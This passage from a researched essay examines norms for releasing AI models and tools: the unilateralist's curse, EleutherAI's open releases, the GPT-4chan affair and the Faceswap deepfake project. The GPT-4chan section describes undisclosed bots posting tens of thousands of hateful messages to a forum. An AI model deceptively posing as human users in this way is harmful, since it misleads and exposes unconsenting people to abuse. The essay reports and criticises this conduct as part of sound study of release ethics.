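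Leahy's decision delayed the first public copy by weeks, because other people were able to make the same choice differently. Suppose that *n* builders each have a working copy, and that each releases it with probability *p*. One builder holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one releases is

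1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each builder has a 10% chance of releasing a model (*p* = 0.1), the chance of a release is 65% with ten builders and 99.5% with fifty. Completely persuading one of the fifty lowers that chance only to 99.4%, but reducing every builder's probability to 1% lowers it to about 40%. Talking to builders one at a time is therefore a poor way to prevent a release unless there are very few of them or the conversation also influences the others. Shlegeris's argument makes more sense than Clark's given this arithmetic, because Shlegeris cared about Leahy's copy mainly as an example to other people.

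*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same formula to show that well-meaning builders can still make a harmful release. In its model, everyone wants the best for the world, and each person estimates the value of an action with some random error. The person with the most favourable estimate acts first, and that estimate is probably too high. If the action's harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

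*The Unilateralist's Curse* recommends that anyone in this position become less willing to act alone. An earlier draft (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a version in which people keep their own opinions but let the group or an accepted institution decide, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Leahy did more or less this when he kept the model to himself but went on defending most of his first essay.

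The assumption of independence does not fit much of what happened in 2019. Every copy described here except Nvidia's used Google's computing service, so Google could have stopped several builders at once by refusing them access. The builders also read one another's work. The Brown students adapted code from Zellers's project, which made their own release easier, and Zellers's team published its largest model that September, reasoning that similar ones were already available. One release can therefore make another more likely. Shared opinion can also make a release less likely. If fifty builders all copied the decision of one respected person with a *p* of 0.1, the chance of a release would be 10%, against 99.5% if each decided separately with the same *p*.

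An average *p* also hides differences between people. If forty-five of the fifty would never release and five certainly would, the average is still 0.1, but a release is certain. Persuading the forty-five doesn't reduce that risk, and they are likely to be the ones who attend the discussions. *n* also includes people who can't build the model but hold a copy, since they can leak it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, leaked in 2022, twelve days after Stability AI began its own staged release by offering access through a hosted service.

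The lone releaser may be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the argument, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their remedy. The formula gives the chance that somebody acts, and that chance is the same whether the act is useful or harmful. Nobody found serious misuse of GPT-2, so the Brown students may have done no harm.

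Whatever *n* was in 2019, it has grown enormously since. Leahy thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did if they had the hardware. The programmer Simon Willison noted that by 2024 a person could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

### From withholding a model to releasing them

Leahy helped found EleutherAI in July 2020, a little over a year after his reversal. It began with a half-serious exchange in another group's chat room about copying GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, which OpenAI offered only as an online service. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI recalls that Leahy still had access to Google's chips from his "GPT-2 misadventures", that the pandemic was at its height and that nobody expected to get very far.

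The volunteers finished two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They regarded the models as practice and left them on a hard drive for several months before publishing them in March 2021. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed that June and performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, came out in early 2022 and was then the largest English language model that the public could download. The cloud company CoreWeave, the volunteers' main supplier of hardware, had offered the processors for GPT-NeoX. In return it wanted thanks, a compressed version that would be easier to run, and public weights, which the volunteers had already planned to release.

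### The case for release, and its limit

Critics raised safety objections from the start, and EleutherAI answered them with three arguments in the essay *Why Release A Large Language Model?* The first was that safety researchers needed access to large models. Some of their work, such as tracing how a model arrives at its answers, requires the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI argued that models of that size were safe enough to study, and that researchers should study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

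Researchers did need access. OpenAI's contract for early users of GPT-2 required them to submit papers for safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds. An independent researcher might reasonably want something better. EleutherAI's later work also supports the argument, since it includes Pythia, a family of models published with snapshots from throughout their training so that others can study how they learn. The appeal to GPT-3's good record is weaker. People used GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, where the company could monitor them and cut them off, so a year without disaster is little evidence of what they would do with weights of their own. Avoiding a world-ending disaster is also a very low standard for a tool that could be used for fraud or harassment.

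The essay also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper revealed that simply building a bigger model worked, and any well-funded group could now do the same. The essay's guess was that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and they would get the technology whatever EleutherAI did.

Neither percentage is a measurement. The general point is persuasive for governments and large companies, and the essay lists half a dozen organisations that had trained big models. But according to Shevlane, Nvidia and Microsoft had withheld the weights of two of those models, so other people could not download them. Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or middling skills and resources. A free download matters most to those people, and one of them later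 turned GPT-J into a hate-speech bot. The essay also remarks that if "random volunteers" could build such a model, just about anyone could, but this overlooks the donated hardware, which most people could not have obtained.

Finally, EleutherAI argued that delaying language models would not protect the public from disinformation. It compared the models to Photoshop, saying that society had learned to cope with doctored photographs without banning the program. It also said that troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already doing more damage, and that companies that put a model behind a paid service could claim credit for safety while giving up almost nothing.

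OpenAI had made the more modest claim that delay gave researchers and the public time to adapt, which can make a delay worthwhile even if it solves nothing permanently. The comparison with Photoshop is also imperfect, because a person needs time to doctor a photograph, while a language model can produce thousands of messages unattended. Still, the evidence from 2019 favours EleutherAI on this point. OpenAI spent most of a year looking for the disinformation it feared and mostly found people discussing it rather than producing it.

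The essay did rule out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX, so the limit never required the volunteers to withhold anything they could build. Size is also an unreliable measure of danger, because later models do much more with the same number of parameters. The group also seems to have followed a stricter rule than the published one. Leahy has since said that under his leadership it would not have released a model that advanced the state of the art, and that it delayed or withheld some discoveries for safety reasons. Outsiders cannot check how often this happened.

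A year after Shlegeris persuaded him to promise not to undercut OpenAI over GPT-2, Leahy led a group that set out to copy GPT-3 without waiting for OpenAI to release anything. Leahy sees no contradiction. He says he never believed in releasing everything, only particular models for particular reasons. But even the group he founded did not keep Shlegeris's norm of respecting another developer's wish to wait as a general rule. Its members kept the habit of asking whether a release was safe, but each builder still decided the answer individually.

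### Later changes

EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023. It now says it has 15 full- and part-time staff, with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. As other organisations began to publish large models, it moved from making them available to studying them. Part of its work is now on how to publish weights that are harder to misuse.

The best example is a method that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Because cheap fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, the researchers removed text relevant to biological weapons before training, so that the model never learned the material. They then tried to teach it by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models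 with existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance from a web search.

This approach doesn't depend on persuading the people who download a model, but the group that trains the model has to do the filtering at the start. It suits knowledge that a developer can identify and leave out, which is harder with something like persuasive writing. *Open technical problems in open weight AI model risk management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer and describes research on tools for this as limited.

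Leahy went on to run Conjecture, an AI company with stricter secrecy rules than were possible on an open chat server. According to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*, he now also works with the campaign group ControlAI and has warned that artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction.

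## GPT-4chan and public condemnation

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about GPT-4chan, a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J that he had fine-tuned to write like the users of a hateful message board. Connor Leahy had asked people to argue with him before he released a model, but Kilcher had that argument only after releasing his. By 5 July, 360 researchers, engineers and students had signed a statement condemning what Kilcher did with GPT-4chan.

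Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* describes Kilcher as chief technology officer of the company DeepJudge, so he was no beginner. But as Vee points out in *Automated Trolling* (2022), he built GPT-4chan on his own, outside any institution, so no ethics board had a say in it. The people who signed the statement could criticise him but had no authority over him.

### Training, deployment and release

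Kilcher did three things that people often discussed as one. First, he trained the model on a public dataset that academics had collected from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous site 4chan. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that the dataset contained 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. The board is notorious for racism, misogyny and conspiracy theories, and the model reproduced all of them.

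Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone there. Nine bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which by his count was more than a tenth of everything on the board that day, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). In total, the bots wrote over 30,000 posts. Users opened threads to work out who was behind them, and some suspected a government team. Blank messages exposed the bots, because the model had learned from people who posted pictures without text, but the bots could not attach pictures.

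Finally, he put the model's weights on Hugging Face, published code for running them on a server, and set up a website where anyone could try the model. He did not release the program that did the posting.

Most critics had little objection to the training. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who opened the discussion on the model's page (as KCramer, in *Decision to Post*), could understand making and testing such a model, but not letting it write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed in the same thread that there was "nothing wrong" with building and testing it, but objected to both the bots and the free download. Other researchers had already trained models to produce hate speech in order to improve the software that detects it. Andrey Kurenkov's long account of the affair in The Gradient (2022) lists four such projects and notes that none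 released its model.

Kilcher also claimed a scientific result. GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Kurenkov objected that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so a model could improve by losing some of what it had learned and answering more randomly. On the written part, an irrelevant answer could count as truthful. Kilcher replied that he had meant to expose a flaw in the test, which Vee considers a legitimate contribution. He could have made the point without publishing the weights, though he told Vice that he did so to let others reproduce his results.

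### Four decisions by Hugging Face

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, confirmed this on Twitter and explained that gating "was just not ready at the time". In hindsight, Tunstall thought the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Hugging Face had much the same opportunity that Buck Shlegeris had with Leahy, and Kilcher's message suggests that he was at least willing to discuss the release. He does not seem to have mentioned the bots. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, wrote that the company would probably have tried to talk him out of the bot experiment if he had asked.

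The company also had no content policy to apply. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) found that its terms of service let it remove anything it had "a concern" about, with almost no guidance on what should cause concern. Its staff therefore improvised their response in public over about two weeks.

Oakden-Rayner alerted a Hugging Face researcher on the day the video appeared. Three days later, Delangue announced that after much internal debate the company would keep the model, as long as Kilcher's warnings stayed prominent and visitors could no longer try it on its page. He thought it might help researchers study places like 4chan, whose text was already in other models' training data. Commenters replied that the company had dealt with the smaller danger, since a visitor to the page could produce only one nasty text at a time, while someone who downloaded the model could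 automate thousands, as Kilcher had just shown. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and commenters asked why it should stay open until the gating feature that Delangue had said was coming.

On 7 June, Hugging Face's engineers in Paris rushed out a first version of gating in response to GPT-4chan and switched it on for the model. Soon afterwards, the company blocked all downloads of the model. Later that month, Tunstall announced that the block would stay because staff "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research (Gahntz, 2023, *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*).

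GPT-4chan had been downloaded more than 1,400 times by the time Hugging Face blocked it. People were sharing links to other copies on Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's own chat server. One user, Aspie96, uploaded the model to the Internet Archive and posted the address in the model's discussion thread on Hugging Face. The company left the thread online, so visitors could still find the link there.

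### Would an ethics board have stopped it?

Oakden-Rayner judged the bots by the standards of medicine, which adopted strict consent rules after a long history of experimenting on people without their agreement. Kilcher had exposed strangers, some of them probably teenagers, to hateful text on a site with a known risk of radicalisation, without telling them or asking anyone's permission. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved what he did. She also wanted Hugging Face to review risky models itself and release them only to applicants who described their research and signed an agreement, as some medical databases do.

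Kilcher told Vice that he was not an academic and that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He argued that users of /pol/ expected bots and foul language, and that his bots were milder than the people. That is a reasonable argument about how much harm he did, but it doesn't address the complaint about deception. His claim to be outside research is also hard to reconcile with his appeal to reproducibility. Kurenkov read messages on Kilcher's chat server showing that he had at first planned to write a paper on whether the board's users could tell the bots from people.

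Ethics review might have helped less than Oakden-Rayner assumed. In 2025 a research team posted undisclosed AI-written messages on a Reddit debating forum with university approval. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by that approval but warned the lead researcher. A board might still have rejected Kilcher's plan, since his bot was modelled on /pol/ and the Reddit messages were not. Even though review did not stop the Reddit experiment, the university was able to warn the researcher afterwards.

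### The demand for a concrete harm

Kilcher repeatedly asked his critics to name one actual harm that came from releasing the model and that people couldn't have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words, but nobody named one.

Some critics rejected the demand for evidence of actual harm. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable, and that nobody has to wait for a fire before criticising a person who hands out the means to start one. This is a good reply to that demand, since the model had been public for only a few days, but it doesn't address the comparison to existing tools. GPT-J and the 4chan posts used to train the model were both public, and they stayed public after Hugging Face blocked it.

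Kurenkov responded to the comparison by arguing that GPT-4chan spared people who could program but knew little about AI from having to choose a dataset and fine-tune a model, which are difficult steps for a newcomer. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant, because most sites require a login, 4chan itself had blocked his bots, and he found it hard to make the model attack a chosen target. Arthur Holland Michel, who writes on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more worried about volume, because one man had produced 30,000 posts in a few days and a coordinated group could produce far more.

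On this evidence, the added danger was probably small, but so was the benefit of an open download. Kilcher offered his records of the bots' conversations only to researchers who contacted him, and Kurenkov saw no reason Kilcher could not have shared the weights the same way.

### What the signatories condemned

Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, published their statement, "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", on 21 June. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. The word "deployment" mattered because they objected to how Kilcher had used the model, which was to post deceptively, without identifying it as a bot. They wrote that this did "not meet any test of reasonableness" and that "his actions deserve censure". They mentioned the release but did not argue separately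 against it, and they did not ask Kilcher or Hugging Face to do anything.

Readers soon lost the distinction. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reported that hundreds of researchers condemned the model's "creation", and Vee says the statement censured its release. A hobbyist who relied on such accounts could easily have concluded that the profession objected to anyone training a model on offensive text.

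Liang and Reich also admitted that the AI community had no agreed norms for releasing and deploying such models, but they thought some conduct was bad enough to condemn anyway. Vee asks whether there was a community to speak for. As she sees it, a few hundred people with credentials were addressing thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who used free tools and had never agreed to anyone's standards.

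Some researchers who disliked the project also disliked the statement. Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but thought a mass letter against one independent researcher seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and wanted something more civil and practical. Tran had a point, since Hugging Face had blocked the downloads two weeks earlier and the bots had stopped before the video came out. The signatories could still influence only how other builders viewed doing the same thing.

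### Two audiences

Opinion varied greatly by platform. Kurenkov found that AI researchers on Twitter were generally critical, as were most commenters on Hugging Face and LessWrong. Users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine-learning forum were generally favourable, so many technically skilled people supported Kilcher. His supporters argued that the project drew attention to a real problem, or that "safety people" were bullying an independent researcher.

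Kilcher's own viewers seem to have enjoyed the video, which had 143,000 views and 6,600 likes within days and became the fifth most viewed on his channel. He earned no advertising money from it. He had expected AI ethics researchers to be angry, and when they were, he tweeted that they were "just mad I Rick rolled them" (tricked them with an internet prank). Condemnation is supposed to make the people who matter to a person think less of him, but Kilcher had often criticised these researchers, and their anger brought him publicity. Kurenkov, who later signed the statement, admitted that criticism does little good when its target expected or wanted a controversy.

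After her exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Being the first to criticize a popular builder by name may be riskier than signing a statement with 359 other people.

Kilcher did not apologise during the affair, and it did not keep him out of open AI work. His Hugging Face profile still lists GPT-4chan and shows that he joined OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot.

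### Gating and disabling since then

Condemnation had more effect on Hugging Face, the model's host, which cared about its reputation among researchers. It published content guidelines in August 2022. Gorwa and Veale found that these set clear rules for comments but left models to a "public discussion", so the company still had no stated principle that covered GPT-4chan. It added one in June 2023, along with a single list of restricted content that included hate speech and harassment. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

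Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) describes the options staff consider when users flag a model as high-risk. Staff can make the model less visible in feeds and trending lists, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access.

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the owner of a gated repository now accepts or rejects each access request, or has requests approved automatically, and can later withdraw a person's access. If gating had been ready in June 2022, Kilcher himself would have decided who was a genuine researcher. Gorwa and Veale doubt that small developers have the time or the motivation to check applicants. They also note that Hugging Face did not verify the contact details people gave, so a gate might be little more than "friction theatre".

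Companies also restrict access to their models, and amateurs can be refused. landrock0720, an independent researcher, wanted to use an image model from Meta to label pictures of industrial materials. Meta rejected the request, and the researcher had to appeal publicly for another review in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*.

Disabling is still the stronger measure. For example, Hugging Face disabled a model that someone had altered to give false answers and uploaded under a near-copy of EleutherAI's name. The notice on the model's page cites the terms of service and the content guidelines in one line. In 2022, senior staff spent days explaining themselves to users over a single model. They could hardly do that for every disputed upload on a site that now holds millions of models.

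Other people have since made similar models. *GPT4chan Series Release* describes two that a hobbyist trained on 4chan posts, excluding /pol/, and says that for a long time after Kilcher's model nobody had made a serious attempt. The condemnation may have put people off, or few people may have wanted such a model.

A closer remake, Yotsuba, uses more than two million threads from /pol/. Its makers, frzr-labs, host it on Hugging Face and say they give access only to verified researchers, institutions and safety teams. They also link to a website where people can try the model. Their terms forbid showing its output to anyone who has not consented, whether by posting it in public or by letting the model talk to people without their knowledge. The signatories condemned almost exactly this conduct, although frzr-labs do not mention the statement. Yotsuba scored nearly eight points lower on TruthfulQA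 than the model it was built from, so it did not reproduce Kilcher's surprising result.

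## A face-swapping project that refused to help misusers

Faceswap is a free program that replaces one person's face with another's in pictures and videos. The program is hard to master, and beginners often need advice. The volunteers who maintain Faceswap refuse to advise anyone who wants to make pornography. They have more influence over their users than the researchers who condemned GPT-4chan had over Yannic Kilcher, who needed nothing that those researchers could withhold.

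### From Reddit to GitHub

Faceswap grew out of code that an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted in 2017. The Stanford engineer Timothy Anderson dates the associated Reddit forum to 2 November of that year. Its members mapped the faces of female celebrities onto pornographic videos and shared the results. The forum became widely known after 11 December, when *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (Cole, 2017) described a fake video of the actor Gal Gadot.

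Other people soon copied the code to GitHub. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *deepfakes_faceswap* dates one copy to 15 December. According to RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap*, the repository that became Faceswap followed four days later. Its founders explained that the earlier copy seemed inactive because nobody had fixed some simple bugs for days. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* reports that in January another Reddit user posted FakeApp, a program that made the process far easier.

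Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018 and tightened its rules on involuntary pornography. By then the code had been on GitHub for more than seven weeks, so the ban scattered the code's users but did not remove it.

To swap a face with an early version of Faceswap, a user collected photographs of two people and ran a command that cut out their faces. A second command trained a model on both sets of faces, which required a modern graphics card. A third put the new face into each picture. For a video, the user had to split it into still images beforehand and rejoin them afterwards with a separate program.

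An early copy of Faceswap's introductory page does not mention consent. Under the heading "For haters", the developers wrote only "Sorry, no time for that." A later version opens with a manifesto in which the developers declare that the program is not for creating porn, for changing faces without consent or for hiding that a face has been changed. They promise "zero tolerance" of unethical uses. Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, an extract from a book, applies nearly the same text to deepfakes in general.

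### Eleven interviews

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, asked members of one face-swapping project how they reasoned about misuse. They do not name the project, but the public statement they quote matches Faceswap's. They chose the project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics, which the researchers considered unusual.

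David Gray Widder first asked the project's leaders for permission and wrote a recruitment message with them, which one of them posted on the project's chat server. The server and the project's message board often had more than 500 users online at once. Eleven people completed interviews, most of which lasted about an hour. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They had typically programmed for seven years and worked with AI for two. Some wrote or tested the code, while others moderated the forums, helped users, or made deepfakes as a hobby or for a living.

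People recruited this way are likely to support the project's rules. Moderators would have banned anyone who openly used the server to get help with pornography, and anyone who made it secretly had little reason to volunteer for an interview. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how committed members justify their choices, but not of how many users made pornography or how many gave up after the project refused to help them. Widder and colleagues warn that what people report in interviews may differ from what they do, and that open-source communities vary too much for one to represent the rest. But several members volunteered unflattering facts about the project, which are easier to believe.

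### A rule that takes little work

The project's norm was that nobody should use the software to make sexual or deceptive videos of people without their consent. The rule on its chat server was stricter, and even discussing sexual content led to an immediate ban.

One leader had no objection to pornography itself but supported the blanket rule for practical reasons. A user who asked for help might be making a video of his wife, or he might have been secretly filming a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter, and the leader was not going to spend time finding out which. The rule meant he did not have to, but it also excluded people whose videos were consensual.

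Refusing to help someone is compatible with Freedom 0, which gives everyone the right to run a program but doesn't oblige volunteers to help them. Leaders told the researchers that they had banned people for requesting forbidden help, often after discussing the case privately. One leader called refusal the "best" means they had.

Many people who wanted to make deepfakes evidently needed help. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, sorted 1,256 archived threads from the banned Reddit forum by subject and found that 49% were about technical resources and assistance.

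The rule's main weakness was that it applied only to what people said on the server, not to what they made at home. A leader admitted that people misusing the program were "not going to tell us". For example, a user can ask why a chin looks blurred without saying whose face it is or what the video shows.

Sometimes the leaders found out about misuse anyway. One of them received crash logs, the reports a program produces when it fails, and could occasionally tell from them that the user had been making pornography. He tried not to read that part. He conceded that one could argue for banning these users as soon as he saw the evidence, but he kept using the logs because they helped him improve the software. This is hard to reconcile with "zero tolerance", because he knew about the misuse and could have acted with almost no effort. His bug fixes presumably helped these users too.

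Not every member fully accepted the norm. One thought it was acceptable to make pornography of a person without their consent as long as nobody else saw it, because he believed most of the harm came from sharing.

### Why the members went no further

Members gave four reasons for not doing more, and they treated the licence as the most final. The project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, alter and pass on the code, and requires people who publish altered versions to use the same terms. A leader said, "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that."

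The project's leader was right that it was too late to change the licence, because relicensing the code would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But Widder and colleagues point out that he had helped choose the GPL. Licences that forbid particular uses existed, though people making pornography anonymously might well have ignored them. The GPL also allowed the developers to build a restriction into their own version of the program, although other people could then remove it.

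The project's leaders discussed adding a filter that would refuse to process pornographic images and a watermark that would identify the results as fake. Many members saw no point, since anyone could remove either one by deleting a few lines of code. Some also disliked the idea of policing what people did on their own computers. One leader thought a filter would do harm because somebody would fork the project and users would move to the fork, whose community would have no ethical guidelines or moderators.

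Another member disagreed. In his experience, people who wanted to make pornography were "not very into" how the software worked and just wanted the result. He thought a restriction would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers. Widder agrees with him in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, a podcast interview, and compares a filter to a speed bump. Widder argues that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women who would otherwise be victims.

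The disagreement comes down to how easily users can find a fork. One skilled person can remove a filter and share the result, and if that version is easy to find, the filter won't stop unskilled users. If it is obscure, badly maintained or full of malware, many will give up. A member recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source program based on the original Reddit code. The leader's fear of losing users to a fork is less convincing. The users most likely to leave over a pornography filter were those who already hid what they were doing, so the project's moderators had little influence over them.

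Many members also believed that deepfake technology would advance whatever they did. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said, and another compared progress to a steam engine that nobody could stop. One leader, discussing the likelihood that someone had used the software to try to influence an election, said they would otherwise have used a competing program.

This argument was correct that people could have got face-swapping software anyway, since several projects offered it and closing one would not have closed the rest. It is much weaker on how good and how easy to use the software would become. Widder replies on the podcast that open-source projects are usually short of labour, so the technology might improve more slowly if volunteers spent their time on something else. Faceswap's own manifesto supports him. By its account, the techniques were "completely ignored outside of academia"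 until one individual assembled them into a working program, which people immediately used to make pornography. Somebody else might have done the same a year later, but even a year's delay would have had some value.

The remaining reason was that a tool is neutral. One member said nobody could blame a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and several others made the same comparison with Photoshop. The view is common outside the project too. In *Stop developing this technology*, a thread addressed to the developer of a rival program, one commenter replied that the critic might as well ban cars, hunting and the internet.

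Widder answers that design makes some uses easier than others. A person can throw a gun like a frisbee, for example, but a gun is poorly designed for that. Other remarks by the members also undercut the claim of neutrality. Some thought that the software was too difficult for people with bad intentions, or that the fakes were too crude to deceive anyone. If they were right, the design does affect who does harm, and the leaders were working to make the program easier to use and its results more realistic. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 count in which 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. That figure covers published videos, so it leaves out hobbyists who only experiment, but no paint manufacturer has a comparable share of customers misusing its product.

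Some members even argued that spreading deepfakes would protect the public by teaching people to distrust video. Such distrust might help against faked news, but it does much less for a woman in a pornographic fake, who can be humiliated by a video that every viewer knows is false.

### Pressure from Google and GitHub

The developers issued their public statement partly because of outside pressure. After press coverage linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub required visitors to sign in to see it, and Discord banned some of its members. One leader told the researchers that the project published its statements in response to Google's and GitHub's actions. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads, and adopted a code of conduct as a condition for lifting the login requirement.

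Another leader remembered the statement as a spontaneous agreement among people who "all happened to be in the same place". Both accounts may be true, since outside pressure can prompt people to write down what they already believe. But reputation clearly mattered a lot. One leader said he would not feel particularly bad if somebody used the software for a purpose he disagreed with, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached.

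Google and GitHub therefore achieved with little effort what years of argument might not have. But they applied the pressure unevenly. The leaders complained that a rival project linked from its GitHub page to a pornographic website and sent users to that site's forum for technical support, apparently without facing any of the same restrictions. Widder and colleagues add that it was unclear whether the project they studied had broken GitHub's content rules.

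The description of the rival fits DeepFaceLab. Timmerman and colleagues counted eight links to the pornographic site MrDeepFakes on its GitHub page. DeepFaceLab also had respectable users, including the company Metaphysic, which used it in an advertisement for the Belgian Football Association, according to Vice's technology site, Motherboard. Builders who compared the two projects could reasonably have concluded that taking a public stand on ethics created extra work and gave them no advantage over a competitor that didn't take one.

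### The forum that did help

MrDeepFakes opened eight days after Reddit's ban. It mainly hosted non-consensual pornography, but it also had a forum, where 42% of threads and 60% of comments were about technical resources and assistance. Beginners whom Faceswap's moderators had turned away could get the advice there from people who approved of what they wanted to make.

From the start of 2020 to August 2021, the forum averaged about 725 posts a month, roughly 9.5% of the Reddit forum's activity at its peak. Reddit's ban probably reduced the number of people discussing deepfakes. The size of the drop is uncertain because the peak came in January 2018, at the height of the publicity, and the count leaves out Discord, Telegram and the videos on MrDeepFakes itself.

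Timmerman and colleagues sampled thirty deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 57% linked directly to DeepFaceLab or its sister program DeepFaceLive, both of which sent users to MrDeepFakes for help. There was little help elsewhere. A search for DeepFaceLab on Stack Overflow, the usual place for programming questions, found fifteen questions, of which six had answers. Someone who only wanted to learn the technique could easily end up on a site where 98.5% of the requests for commissioned videos were for non-consensual pornography.

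Timmerman and colleagues call this a cautionary tale about banning a whole community at once, including its technical help. Some posters on MrDeepFakes considered non-consensual pornography unethical, but many saw the site as the only place that would not eventually ban them. Faceswap, by contrast, kept offering technical help on its server to people who accepted its rules. That may have been its most useful contribution, though nobody has measured how many beginners it drew away from MrDeepFakes.

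### GitHub's policy on deepfake tools

For years GitHub had no specific rule on such software. In 2019 it used its general policy to remove copies of DeepNude, an app that generated fake nude images of women. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company investigated reports of abuse but did not proactively monitor what users uploaded.

GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (April 2024) proposed banning projects that are "designed for" making non-consensual intimate images or disinformation, or that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" doing so. The company wanted to keep code that researchers could learn from. It modeled the proposal on its malware rule, which lets security researchers publish dangerous code but bars anyone from hosting a project that is actively doing harm.

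GitHub gave users 30 days to comment on the proposal. In the public thread, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one user asked whether the policy would ban Stable Diffusion, which people commonly used to make deepfakes, and whether it would be largely ineffective if it didn't. Staff replied that the policy would not ban general-purpose tools or uncensored models shared for research. They said they would look at how a project described its purpose and at the context around it.

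DeepFaceLab's developer then wrote in the thread that GitHub would remove his repository in three days. Support staff had told him to delete his links to MrDeepFakes. He protested that they led only to the forum, and warned that the policy would drive researchers underground and leave nobody with material for training deepfake detectors. He had intended to publish an improved face-swapping method but would now give it only to "VIP customers". GitHub's staff answered that they wanted the project to stay public with a few modifications, and offered him more time.

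GitHub was asking DeepFaceLab only to remove the links. The project could have kept all its code, and its users could have made the same videos. Removing the links would still have had some effect, because beginners used them to find people who would teach them to make pornography.

The policy came into force after the comment period. The list in GitHub's current version covers sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and sexually explicit media of people without their consent, but no longer includes disinformation. Staff may consider a project's documentation, the sites it links to and "the nature of support provided by the project maintainers". Refusing to help misusers, which Faceswap's leaders had described as the most they could do, can now count in a project's favour when GitHub decides whether to keep hosting it.

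The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, reports in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that GitHub removed several repositories under the policy, including DeepFaceLab. The group credits its own campaign, although it complains that GitHub never acknowledged its emails. It also says that people used DeepFaceLab's code to make 95% of all deepfakes. That figure deserves little trust, because DeepFaceLab advertised nearly the same one on its own page, a copy of which is still available on another code host. In *An Ecosystem of Exploitation*, the group still calls GitHub a "hotbed" of repositories for sexual deepfakes.

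### Software that needs no advice

Faceswap has outlasted its rival on GitHub. Gitpedia's *deepfakes/faceswap* lists new installers from 21 December 2025 that set up the other software the program needs and put a shortcut on the desktop, so users no longer have to install anything by hand. The developers have removed part of the difficulty that some members had counted on to keep out people with bad intentions.

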